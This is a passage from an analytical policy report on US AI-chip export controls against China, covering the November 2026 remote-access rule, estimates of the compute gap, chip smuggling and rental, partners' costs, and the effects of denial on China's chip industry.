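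The Biden administration's last major step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It also blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier limits, and then allowed them again that summer. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick talked about selling China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials were so angry that they told companies not to buy the H20.

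The United States loosened its export controls further that autumn. In September 2025 the Commerce Department had extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, but it suspended that extension for a year from 10 November (Federal Register, 2025). In December the administration agreed to sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, and in January 2026 it moved such chips to case-by-case review. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November.

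By then policy was tightening again. In May 2026 Commerce reminded sellers that the 2023 rule on companies headquartered in China was still in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. That summer the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released a strong model, Kimi K3, which drew attention to the Nvidia chips that Chinese firms were legally renting abroad. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that American officials had begun to map these arrangements.

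### What the November 2026 rule does

The Bureau of Industry and Security released the resulting rule on 16 November 2026, as President Trump was leaving for a summit in China, and it took effect three days later. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

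Before the rule, a Malaysian company could buy thousands of Nvidia chips and rent all of them to Alibaba. Now the seller needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million across all the sites an operator runs as a single system. An H200 scores nearly 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. That is a small number for a lab that wants to train a leading model, but a small company renting a few racks would stay below it.

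The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also covers data centres that take on Chinese customers after buying their chips. Those that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face export restrictions. Officials will decide on licences case by case. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. This exception is generous to firms such as ByteDance, if officials can tell one use of a chip from another.

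A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. The Commerce Department considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these five countries. Companies with an American headquarters or parent don't need the licence if the seller files reports. Microsoft could therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia with chips that would require a licence if a Malaysian competitor bought them. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to persuade a foreign factory that an advanced chip they have ordered is not meant for AI.

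*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. This involves no export, because the chips never leave the country.

### Estimates of the compute gap

Nobody publishes a full count of China's AI chips, so analysts estimate it from shipments, factory output and what they can learn about smuggling. Their estimates of the American lead range from about threefold to about sevenfold.

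The lowest estimate of the American lead, about threefold, comes from counting chips. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. The gap in computing power would be wider because American chips are better on average. Including smuggled chips and Chinese use of foreign data centres, which CSIS left out, would narrow it.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, instead compares where computing clusters are located. It estimates that about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in 2025 and 14 percent were in China, a ratio of a little over five to one. By this method, a data centre in Malaysia that serves only Alibaba counts towards neither country.

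Rhodium Group's measure is closer to what matters for a race. It divides the compute installed in the United States by all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad, and starts from a ratio of about six, similar to Wang's figure of seven. The measure isn't quite symmetrical, because it leaves out American companies' foreign data centres.

Rhodium then projects the ratio to 2030 under two policies. In the transactional one, Washington lets Chinese firms rent American chips, but only through the large American cloud companies. In the strict one, it stops smuggling and remote rental and withdraws the H200 licences.

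| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China's own chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transactional | 7 times (the peak) | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

China's own chip output has a much larger effect on the ratio of American to Chinese compute under strict enforcement, when Chinese firms have few other chips. Suppose that American compute in 2030 is 100 units in every case. Under the transactional policy, China would have 20 units if its domestic output grows slowly and 33 if it grows fast. Under the strict policy, it would have about 6 or 20. Fast domestic growth would therefore add about 14 units under either policy, roughly as much as strict enforcement would take away.

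Strict enforcement with fast growth in Chinese chip production ends at the same fivefold gap as the transactional policy with slow growth. If the controls caused the fast growth, the United States would have gained a few years with a very wide gap but no lasting advantage. Slow growth looks more likely for the next year or two. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, projects that Huawei will produce only about 2 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2027, even on generous assumptions.

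The ratio also depends on how fast the United States builds. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that new American power sources took five years on average to connect to the grid in 2023, up from less than two in the early 2000s. They found that a one-year delay costs a typical data centre more than a doubling of its electricity price would. China generates almost two and a half times as much electricity as the United States and has enough power for every chip it can make or buy. If local opposition or a shortage of power slowed American construction, the gap would shrink even if nothing changed in China.

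Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies. In that case the strict figures are an upper limit, because they assume a level of enforcement the United States has never achieved.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. This fits Rhodium's result fairly well, since removing half of China's compute would widen a sixfold gap to twelvefold.

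SemiAnalysis tracks the production and destination of AI chips. It estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*). That would be about seven times the power used by OpenAI's large site in Abilene, Texas, which was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts in December 2025.

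According to Nanos and colleagues, China reports importing 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending. Much of the mismatch arises because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it goes first, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears in only one set of figures. Many of these servers are also ordinary ones that anyone may legally sell to China. But the servers shipped from Malaysia and Indonesia have an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, and only AI servers cost that much. SemiAnalysis estimates the value of these shipments at $11 billion or more in 2026.

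The public figures support only part of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate. $11 billion buys about 27,500 servers at $400,000 each, or 220,000 chips if each server holds eight. Those chips would draw less than half a gigawatt. The rest of the estimate depends on earlier years, other routes and SemiAnalysis's private data, which outsiders cannot check. Large-scale smuggling seems well established, though its exact size is uncertain.

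The Singaporean company Megaspeed shows why enforcement has been weak. According to Grunewald, it reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, more than three times the number of H200s that China had received under licence. Megaspeed put chips in South-East Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and others. Such rentals were generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China, although Alibaba had reportedly lent Megaspeed money.

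In late 2025 the US government asked Nvidia to check where the chips were, which left the company that had sold them to look for wrongdoing. Nvidia found about 86,000 and could not find the other 50,000. It later said that visits to more warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. But Nvidia told American officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, and two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Rhodium cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted it, and that it delayed putting Megaspeed on the Entity List for months. The department added Megaspeed to the list on 23 November 2026, after the press had taken up the story.

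Some cases would have been easy to question earlier. A little-known Bangkok firm reportedly received servers worth about $2.5 billion. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, while all the data centres in Thailand together have only a few hundred. Anyone who compared the order with that capacity could have seen the problem, but the seller had little reason to check when doing so would probably only lose it the sale.

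Nanos and colleagues cite reports that, in response to the new rule, Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries and banks have put loans for related projects on hold. The lasting effect will probably be smaller, because companies tend to halt all affected business until they understand a new rule.

Closing the rental market also makes Chinese AI harder to monitor. Patel and colleagues, who support some other controls, argue that renting lets the United States watch what Chinese labs are doing and cut them off almost instantly. Farrell and Newman call these two powers the panopticon and the chokepoint, and Washington has neither over smuggled chips. If the rule ends legal rental and smuggling continues, China will have less compute, but outsiders will know less about what it has, and an agreement on limits will be harder to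 verify.

### A large lead in chips and a small lead in models

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than one would expect from the hardware figures. Wang put them six to nine months behind, and Goujon and colleagues rate the two sides' models as even. But American labs have stronger models they have not released, so the gap between the two sides' best models is probably wider than the gap between their public ones.

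Chinese labs are six to nine months behind, a smaller gap than the one in hardware. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model of an agreement, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute is 2.8 doublings behind, or about 17 months. Chinese labs would be that far behind if models depended only on a country's total compute.

Part of the explanation is that American compute is split among several leading labs and their millions of customers. CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one lab to keep up. It thinks China could already match the largest American training cluster of the time, which had about 100,000 GPUs, but expects matching American clusters to get much harder by 2030 as training runs grow. The gap in models could therefore widen even if the ratio of compute stayed the same.

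The best Chinese labs also have better access to chips than a national average suggests, because they can rent them abroad. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents indicating that Moonshot also rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents.

Copying probably matters at least as much. A leading lab runs many experiments that fail, and a follower can skip most of them once it knows which approach worked. It can read published research and examine models that anyone can download. It can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. None of this requires as much compute as the original discovery.

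The explanations lead to different forecasts for the November rule. If Chinese labs have kept up mainly by renting and smuggling chips, strict enforcement should widen the gap in models during 2027. The effect would be delayed because the labs keep the chips they already have and a new model takes months to train. If they have kept up mainly by copying, the gap will change little, and American labs would gain more from protecting their methods. If smuggling and rental do fall but the gap has not widened by the end of 2027, that would be strong evidence for copying.

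Besides training models, a bloc with seven times as many chips can serve roughly seven times as many customers with a similar model, or run seven times as many AI agents on research. If AI takes over most of AI research, those agents could turn a hardware lead into a growing lead in models. According to Rhodium Group, this is why Anthropic and many hawks see a limited window in which to use the American advantage. The capacity to serve customers also benefits Chinese models, because American chips and cloud services give them a platform on which to spread, as Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*. For example, a customer in Brazil can run a downloaded Chinese model on Nvidia chips that no estimate counts as Chinese.

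Each government can find a figure that gives it a reason to race. American officials feel pressed for time because they see a rival a few months behind, while Chinese officials see a hardware gap that may double within a year.

### What the partners give up

Several countries in the bloc help make AI chips, but within the bloc the United States uses most of them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the European Union has less than 5 percent of the world's advanced AI compute, and they know of no major operating AI cluster in South Korea, which makes most of the high-bandwidth memory. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute. America's partners are therefore giving up sales to China to protect a mainly American lead.

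The Netherlands and Japan limit sales of their newest chipmaking machines to China but let their companies sell many others there. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, and since September 2023 it has also required licences for the more advanced DUV machines. ASML has given up some sales as a result, but China still provided more than a third of its sales in 2024, mostly by buying older models. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, without naming China in the rule. Its largest toolmaker, Tokyo Electron, still made more than 40 percent of its sales in China in the year to March 2024.

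South Korea had less choice. Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory factories in China that depend on American equipment, so Washington can hurt them by refusing permission for upgrades. In 2025 it replaced their standing permission with approvals that they must renew each year. The December 2024 rule also ended sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, which mainly hurt Samsung. That rule partly exempted Japanese and Dutch toolmakers because their governments had their own controls, but it did not exempt South Korean or Taiwanese toolmakers.

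TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020 because an American rule required it, and Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own control list in 2025. Taiwan has been less willing to move its factories. When Lutnick proposed in 2025 that half of the chips for American customers be made in the United States, Taiwan's government refused. Many Taiwanese believe that the island's factories give other countries a reason to defend it, so they see moving them as a security risk as well as a financial loss.

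China can also punish a partner directly. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in Nijmegen. Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, European carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch suspended the takeover order within weeks. The dispute was about who ran the company, not AI, but other governments could see how quickly a small country gave way.

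The clearest collective resistance from American partners was to the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule gave about 18 close allies nearly unrestricted access to chips and limited access for most other countries, including Poland, Switzerland and Singapore. Morrison Foerster notes that the Trump administration abandoned enforcement amid protests from industry and American partners and allies. American chip companies wanted the same outcome, so it is hard to say how much the foreign protests achieved. But the episode suggests partners object more to limits on their own access to chips than to limits on China's.

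### How third countries have responded

None of the South-East Asian governments has openly defied the November rule. Malaysia told its data centres to comply, although its industry has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021 (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Singapore said it did not condone companies using their links with the country to evade other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Its minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, said that talks with American officials were under way and that Singapore was continuing its own investigation of Megaspeed (Stan, *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*, 2026).

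These governments are complying because the rule threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the licensing system, and because they have no other source of comparable chips. But Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, writes that the crackdown could end the region's data centre boom. A local operator that built for Chinese tenants when this was legal may now have to sell its chips, perhaps to an American company that needs no licence. If China can one day offer adequate chips without such conditions, these countries will have a reason to buy some.

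### Whether the coalition acts as one hegemon

In most respects the United States sets policy for the bloc and the other members adjust. It can do this because its rules apply directly to foreign companies that use American technology, whether or not their governments agree. Cooperation is weaker where the United States needs another government's consent, as it does to limit repairs of machines that Chinese factories already own. American officials pressed for such limits in 2024, but the Dutch and Japanese governments were slow to agree.

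The partners do get protection and a large market in return. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a more equal bargain, in which democracies would speed up approval of one another's data centres, study AI safety together and adopt common rules for reporting incidents. The same paper argues that a clear democratic lead would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. Goujon and colleagues add that the United States cannot match China's industrial scale alone and needs its allies' demand and factories. Both papers propose changes to how the bloc works. At present its members coordinate restrictions on what China can buy, but there is much less sign that they use their control of chips to set safety standards for themselves or others.

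The United States is not a single actor either. The Commerce Department runs export controls, but other parts of the government wrote the latest one. Policy also changes often. In eighteen months the United States dropped a worldwide licensing system, approved H200 sales to China and then restricted the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. A dominant country that changes policy this often can still deny its rival chips, because companies that fear the next rule will hold back shipments anyway, but it will find it harder to credibly promise chips in return for restraint.

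## Whether denial sped up China's chip programme

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called American chip controls a failure. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped from 95 to 50 percent in four years, and that the controls had given Chinese rivals the energy and government support to develop faster. The technology analyst Paul Triolo made a similar case that year in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, pointing to Huawei's attempt to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. The usual reply is that Beijing had chosen self-reliance by 2014 and would have pursued it whatever Washington did.

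Both sides could be right, because denial may have had different effects on China's effort, on the number of good chips it makes, and on how much its labs get out of each chip. Each effect is the difference from what would have happened if China had had free access to foreign chips and machines.

### The plan before the controls

China set up a national chip fund in 2014. Its first round raised about $21 billion, according to *Semiconductor Geopolitics and Strategic Competition* (Amalia, Alamsyah and colleagues, 2026). In 2015 China launched Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that aimed to make 70 percent of the chips the country used by 2025. Progress was slow. The research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China supplied about 16 percent of the Chinese market in 2020, and Chinese-owned firms only about 6 percent. Some of the money was wasted. In Wuhan, a company called HSMC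 promised a factory costing nearly $20 billion and collapsed in 2021 without producing chips commercially.

Progress was slow partly because Chinese companies did not share the government's goal. Beijing could fund Chinese toolmakers, but it had trouble creating demand for their machines. A factory that could buy a proven American etching machine had little reason to risk its output on a Chinese one, so Chinese toolmakers had few demanding customers to learn from.

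Denial also began before the broad controls of October 2022. In 2018 Washington barred American firms from selling to the telecoms company ZTE, which stopped its main operations within weeks. Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and SMIC in 2020. The chip fund's second round, of $29 billion, dates from 2019. Comparing China before and after October 2022 therefore only shows what changed when existing denial was tightened.

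### More money and new customers

The third round of the fund, in May 2024, raised $47.5 billion, roughly a fifth more than the $40 billion or so it would have raised if it had grown by the same percentage as the second. Three rounds are a weak basis for a trend, and the second may already have been partly a reaction to the bans on ZTE and Huawei. The sum is also modest by the industry's standards, since TSMC alone spent about $41 billion on factories and equipment in 2025. After the 2022 controls, ChinaTalk's *A Bombshell For U.S.-China Tech Relations* relayed a Reuters report that Beijing was preparing more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion) of support for the industry, about three times what the 2024 round raised.

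Purchases of machinery are better evidence of a change. According to the industry association SEMI, spending on chipmaking equipment in China rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to almost $50 billion in 2024, while spending in the rest of the world fell from about $79 billion to $68 billion. Foreign-owned factories account for some of the spending in China, and much of it went on stockpiling foreign machines. But trade expectations theory predicts that buyers will stockpile when they think they will soon lose their supplier.

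Companies also became more willing to buy domestic equipment and chips. Sixth Tone quoted an investor at a state-owned fund who said after the 2022 controls that even firms not subject to them needed to consider domestic or non-American equipment. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* found that Chinese buyers switched to domestic chips after 2022, mostly simple ones for cars and appliances. China now has about half of the world's capacity for these chips, after expanding it four times faster than global demand grew since 2014. That expansion started long before the main controls, but the controls gave private firms a reason to buy the chips.

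The state has also taken more control. In 2023 the Communist Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission, which CSIS places at the level of the party's top leadership. Its head, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, also runs the group that directs research money to "bottleneck technologies". In December 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. That rule would have been hard to impose while all chipmakers could buy better machines abroad.

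Denial therefore probably did increase the effort. The case is stronger for companies than for the government, whose spending was already climbing.

### What the factories produce

Huawei's phones show why more effort does not have to mean faster progress. In 2020 Huawei sold a phone with a 5-nanometre chip made by TSMC. It then lost access to TSMC, and its next high-end phone chip, in the Mate 60 of August 2023, was a 7-nanometre one made by SMIC. CSIS called this chip a legitimate breakthrough because American controls had aimed to keep Huawei and SMIC from making anything more advanced than 10 nanometres. The chip was a great advance for SMIC, which gained a customer it would never have had otherwise, but after three years of work Huawei had a less advanced chip than the one it sold in 2020.

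Making such chips in quantity has been harder. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips (the share that work) had reached nearly 40 percent, up from about 20 percent a year earlier. At 40 percent, a factory has to process two and a half times as many wafers as it would if every chip worked. CSIS projected that Huawei would supply 1.9 million Ascend accelerators, its main AI chips, over 2024 and 2025. But the analyst Gregory Allen estimates that TSMC made more than two million of the pieces of silicon inside Ascend chips, for a customer that passed them on to Huawei. So a good part of this apparently domestic supply came from a failure to enforce export controls.

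Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that domestic chips now have more than half of China's AI chip market. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expects Huawei and the chip designer Cambricon to dominate sales for AI servers. But Chinese firms' market share can rise even if they make no more chips. Suppose they sell 40 chips in China and Nvidia sells 60. If the United States blocks 40 of Nvidia's, the Chinese firms' share rises from 40 to 67 percent, while the country's total supply falls from 100 chips to 60.

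Other figures for 2026 suggest steady growth more than a leap. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), in the state-owned Global Times, reports that SMIC's capacity reached about 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month in September, 10 percent more than a year earlier. Most of that capacity makes older kinds of chip. Huawei has brought forward one version of its next accelerator, the Ascend 960, by three quarters to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), also in the Global Times. The chip still trails Nvidia's best, and the Straits Times article *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) describes how Huawei tries to compensate with large clusters and its own memory.

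Memory is a second bottleneck, because the December 2024 rule cut off foreign high-bandwidth memory. The Chinese firm CXMT began mass production with its fifth-generation memory process in September 2026, Ma reports, but the chips it announced are a type used mainly in phones. High-bandwidth memory requires stacking memory chips and connecting them through thousands of tiny holes. China is closer to the leading firms in storage memory, which is less critical for AI accelerators. Amalia and colleagues write that YMTC's method of bonding layers was good enough for Samsung to consider licensing it.

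The hardest part is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. CSIS describes two Chinese routes, one that follows ASML's method and a more experimental one that gets its light from an electron beam. Huawei reportedly hoped to make 5-nanometre chips by the first route by 2026. According to a Reuters investigation from December 2025, a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype that produced EUV light but no working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In Tao's article, a Chinese industry expert said in November 2026 that the most advanced lithography machines were still the remaining bottleneck. If the Dutch had not refused to sell EUV machines, this project would hardly exist, but SMIC would probably be making better chips today.

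### Firms that lost access and firms that did not

Several economists have compared Chinese firms subject to American export controls with similar firms that were not. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, used an older rule that allowed an unusually good comparison. In 2006 Washington proposed to control 77 categories of goods that could help the Chinese military, then dropped 18 after a review. The rule on the other 59 took effect in June 2007. Liu and colleagues tracked two groups of firms up to 2013: those that had imported any of the 59 and those that had imported only the dropped ones.

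Firms exposed to the rule cut their imports of the controlled goods from the United States by almost 90 percent and did not fully replace them with goods from other countries. Relative to the comparison group, their research spending rose by 49 percent and their patent applications by 41 percent. Private firms accounted for most of the response. At the same time, the exposed firms' sales fell by 3.4 percent.

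Patent applications in the relevant fields by Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods rose by 361 percent, but from a very low base. The increase was about 0.07 applications per supplier per year, or from about two to about nine a year for every 100 suppliers. Liu and colleagues also had to identify suppliers from tax records that began in 2014, seven years after the rule. Some firms may appear in those records because they had learned to replace an import, which would exaggerate the effect.

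The evidence for a rise in research spending is weaker than for a rise in patents. The rise in spending was no longer statistically significant when Liu and colleagues matched each exposed firm with a very similar one. Some of the goods that officials dropped were also available to China elsewhere, so their importers were under less pressure to begin with.

*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found the opposite for companies on the Entity List. The researchers compared listed firms with others in the same sector that had similar patent histories. Listing reduced patent applications by 9.9 percent, or 14 percent after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors.

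These results can be reconciled, because a company that loses a research partner loses knowledge, while one that loses a component has a specific thing to replace. Cao and colleagues also found a modest rise in patents in the fields that supply the sanctioned fields, similar to what Liu and colleagues found for suppliers. Denial seems to hurt the firms it targets and help the Chinese firms that sell to them.

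Most other studies of the Entity List find that innovation rose after companies were listed. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, studied companies on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and found that being added to the Entity List raised patents and research spending, mainly where competition was intense. But *The Impact of the Trade War* (2024) found that sanctions had no significant effect on Chinese innovation, though American tariffs reduced it. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compared fields of technology instead of firms. It found that American patent filings in China fell by 12 to 40 percent in restricted fields relative to other fields, while filings by Chinese applicants did not fall significantly.

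A company can patent more even as it becomes much smaller. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, examined 149 firms on the Entity List and estimated that listing cut their revenue by 58 percent, workforce by 33 percent and assets by 36 percent. Listing had no clear effect on solvency, but the study could include only firms that kept reporting for at least three years, which leaves out any that failed quickly. It also could not detect whether firms moved business into new, unlisted companies.

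Suppose a firm has revenue of 100 and spends 10 on research. After it is placed on an export control list, its revenue falls to 42 and it raises the share spent on research from 10 to 15 percent, which comes to only 6.3. Studies that measure research as a share of revenue could therefore report a success for self-reliance even though the firm's research spending fell.

None of these comparisons would show the effect of Beijing subsidising every chipmaker in response to American controls, because listed and unlisted firms would both benefit. Patents are also a poor measure of progress in EUV lithography, where the difficulty is making thousands of known parts work together reliably. The studies support the claim that denial increases effort, especially among private firms and suppliers, but they provide little evidence on whether China will make advanced chips sooner.

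### Getting more from scarce chips

A lab that cannot buy more chips can try to use the ones it has more efficiently. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which have slower connections than the chips sold elsewhere. Its engineers rewrote low-level software to work around those connections and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half as much memory as 16-bit ones. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) described similar work at Tencent, whose Hunyuan-Large model ran on H20s, and concluded that such gains had eroded the American advantage. Abiri cites a Brookings argument that the controls may even have accelerated Chinese progress in this way.

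Scarcity probably influenced which problems Chinese engineers worked on, but efficiency was improving quickly without it. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months since 2012, mostly in places with no chip controls. American labs also want cheaper training, and they could use DeepSeek's methods once it published them, so a country with seven times as many chips kept that advantage.

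Huawei's clusters make up for weaker chips by using more of them, which takes more electricity. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, links 384 Ascend chips and outperforms Nvidia's comparable 72-chip system, but uses about four times as much power. China has enough electricity for this, but it is short of chips, so it is less clear that it can supply five times as many per system.

Distillation saves compute by training a model on a stronger model's answers. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to produce answers like the rest. The new model learns from worked solutions instead of finding good answers by trial and error, which takes more compute. DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025, when it used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its R1 model, to make much smaller models better at reasoning.

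Labs everywhere distil their own models. The dispute is over Chinese labs distilling American models, whose terms of use forbid it. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, from November, an American official called distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models is narrowing, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

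Chip controls make distillation more attractive, but labs would have reason to distil without them, since copying would be cheaper than discovery even for a lab with plenty of chips. A model trained on another's answers usually stays behind that model, and serving it to customers takes as many chips as serving any other model of its size. Distillation can therefore keep Chinese labs close to the leading models but does little to help them overtake. Tao cites a CNBC report that measures against distillation, together with tighter chip controls, could widen the gap between the two countries' models through 2027.

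### When Beijing turned the chips down

China's behaviour since 2025 suggests that denial is not the only thing driving its chip programme, because offers of chips do not seem to have weakened it. After Washington allowed the H20 again in July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. In September, according to the Financial Times, officials told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. In November, Reuters reported that Beijing had banned foreign AI chips from new data centres that received state money. Chinese customs officers then held up the H200 in January 2026, shortly after Washington had agreed to its sale. The small number of H200s that had arrived by November therefore reflects obstacles on both sides.

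Rhodium Group describes Beijing as practising a kind of self-denial, giving up useful American chips to make its companies rely on Chinese ones. This is a serious problem for Huang's argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent, because the strategy can work only if Beijing lets its companies buy them. The officials who run China's chip programme understand that strategy as well as Nvidia does.

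Denial may still have mattered, despite the refusals. Trade expectations theory implies that a planner who saw what happened to ZTE and Huawei would avoid depending on the H200 even when it was on sale. Earlier denial may have created a distrust that later sales could not remove. Whether or not it did, ending denial now would probably not end the programme.

Easing export controls might slow China's chip programme. Beijing had to tell companies not to buy Nvidia's chips because many of them still wanted to. If Beijing relaxed that pressure, Huawei would lose orders and some of the experience it gains from filling them.

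### Minerals in return

China has also answered denial with denial. It produces about 98 percent of the world's raw gallium and more than half of its germanium, metals used in radar, fibre optics and some chips, and it dominates the refining of rare earths, which go into strong magnets. Its restrictions have often followed Western ones within days:

| Date | Western step | Chinese response | Later concession |
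| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2023 | Dutch licences for advanced DUV machines | Licences for gallium and germanium | None |
| October 2023 | Second American chip package | Licences for graphite | None |
| December 2024 | American controls on high-bandwidth memory and more tools | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | China suspended the ban for a year in November 2025 |
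| April to July 2025 | American tariffs, then limits on chip-design software | Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | China resumed deliveries; the United States dropped the software limits |
| September and October 2025 | Entity List extended to subsidiaries | Much wider rare-earth rules, some covering goods made abroad | Each side suspended its measure for a year |

CSIS's *Collateral Damage* notes that China refines more than 90 percent of the world's graphite, a key material in electric car batteries. China's early measures caused shortages and higher prices but won no concessions from Washington. The magnet licences of 2025 worked much better because carmakers began halting production within weeks. Commerce Secretary Lutnick described the return of the H20 as part of the magnet deal.

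So far China has used restrictions on mineral exports to get new American measures reversed and to discourage further ones, but the core American controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines remain in place. In return, China has mostly given up its newest restrictions but kept its licensing system, so it can slow mineral deliveries again. Rhodium Group expects fear of retaliation to keep Washington from fully enforcing its controls.

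Minerals also offer a test of Huang's argument with the roles reversed, since China cut its rare-earth export quotas in 2010. Liu and colleagues cite research by Laura Alfaro and others which found that the cuts led to new supply and more innovation outside China in industries that used rare earths. The cuts increased efforts to find alternatives but left most of the dependence in place, and fifteen years later Western carmakers still could not do without Chinese magnets. This is partly because China relaxed its quotas and prices fell, which ruined several of the new mines. Western governments did not protect those mines as Beijing now protects Huawei.

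### How much of a crash programme it is

A crash programme, as defined here, is a state-driven effort to reach a technical goal, in which speed takes priority over cost and ordinary safeguards. The EUV project comes closest. It has a deadline and state direction, Reuters describes it as highly secret, and people involved compared it to the Manhattan Project. SMIC also meets the cost part of the definition, because it makes advanced chips at yields too low for a commercial factory to survive.

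Most of China's chip programme looks less like a crash project. It is an industrial policy that began in 2014 and grew under pressure, much of it through companies such as Cambricon that have shareholders and sell to ordinary customers. Beijing has also kept financial safeguards. In 2022 it opened corruption investigations into several managers of the chip fund, which slowed investment for a time. There is little public evidence that Chinese chip factories have relaxed rules on toxic chemicals or worker safety because of the export controls. The programme is probably best described as an old one that contains a few crash projects. Denial seems responsible for much of the urgency in those projects and for Chinese companies' new willingness to buy from one another.

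Rushing chip production also carries different risks from rushing AI development. The reactor at Mayak was dangerous in itself, whereas a badly made accelerator mostly delays its buyer's work. Pressure to use domestic chips can delay a model. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips at the authorities' urging, but went back to Nvidia chips for training after repeated failures, which delayed the release. Such a delay gives a lab no extra time for testing if its engineers spend it fixing failed training runs, and a lab behind schedule may be tempted to test less. Better domestic chips would remove the delay and might remove the temptation too, but they would also let Chinese labs build more powerful models sooner.

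## Whether the gap has changed precautions on either side

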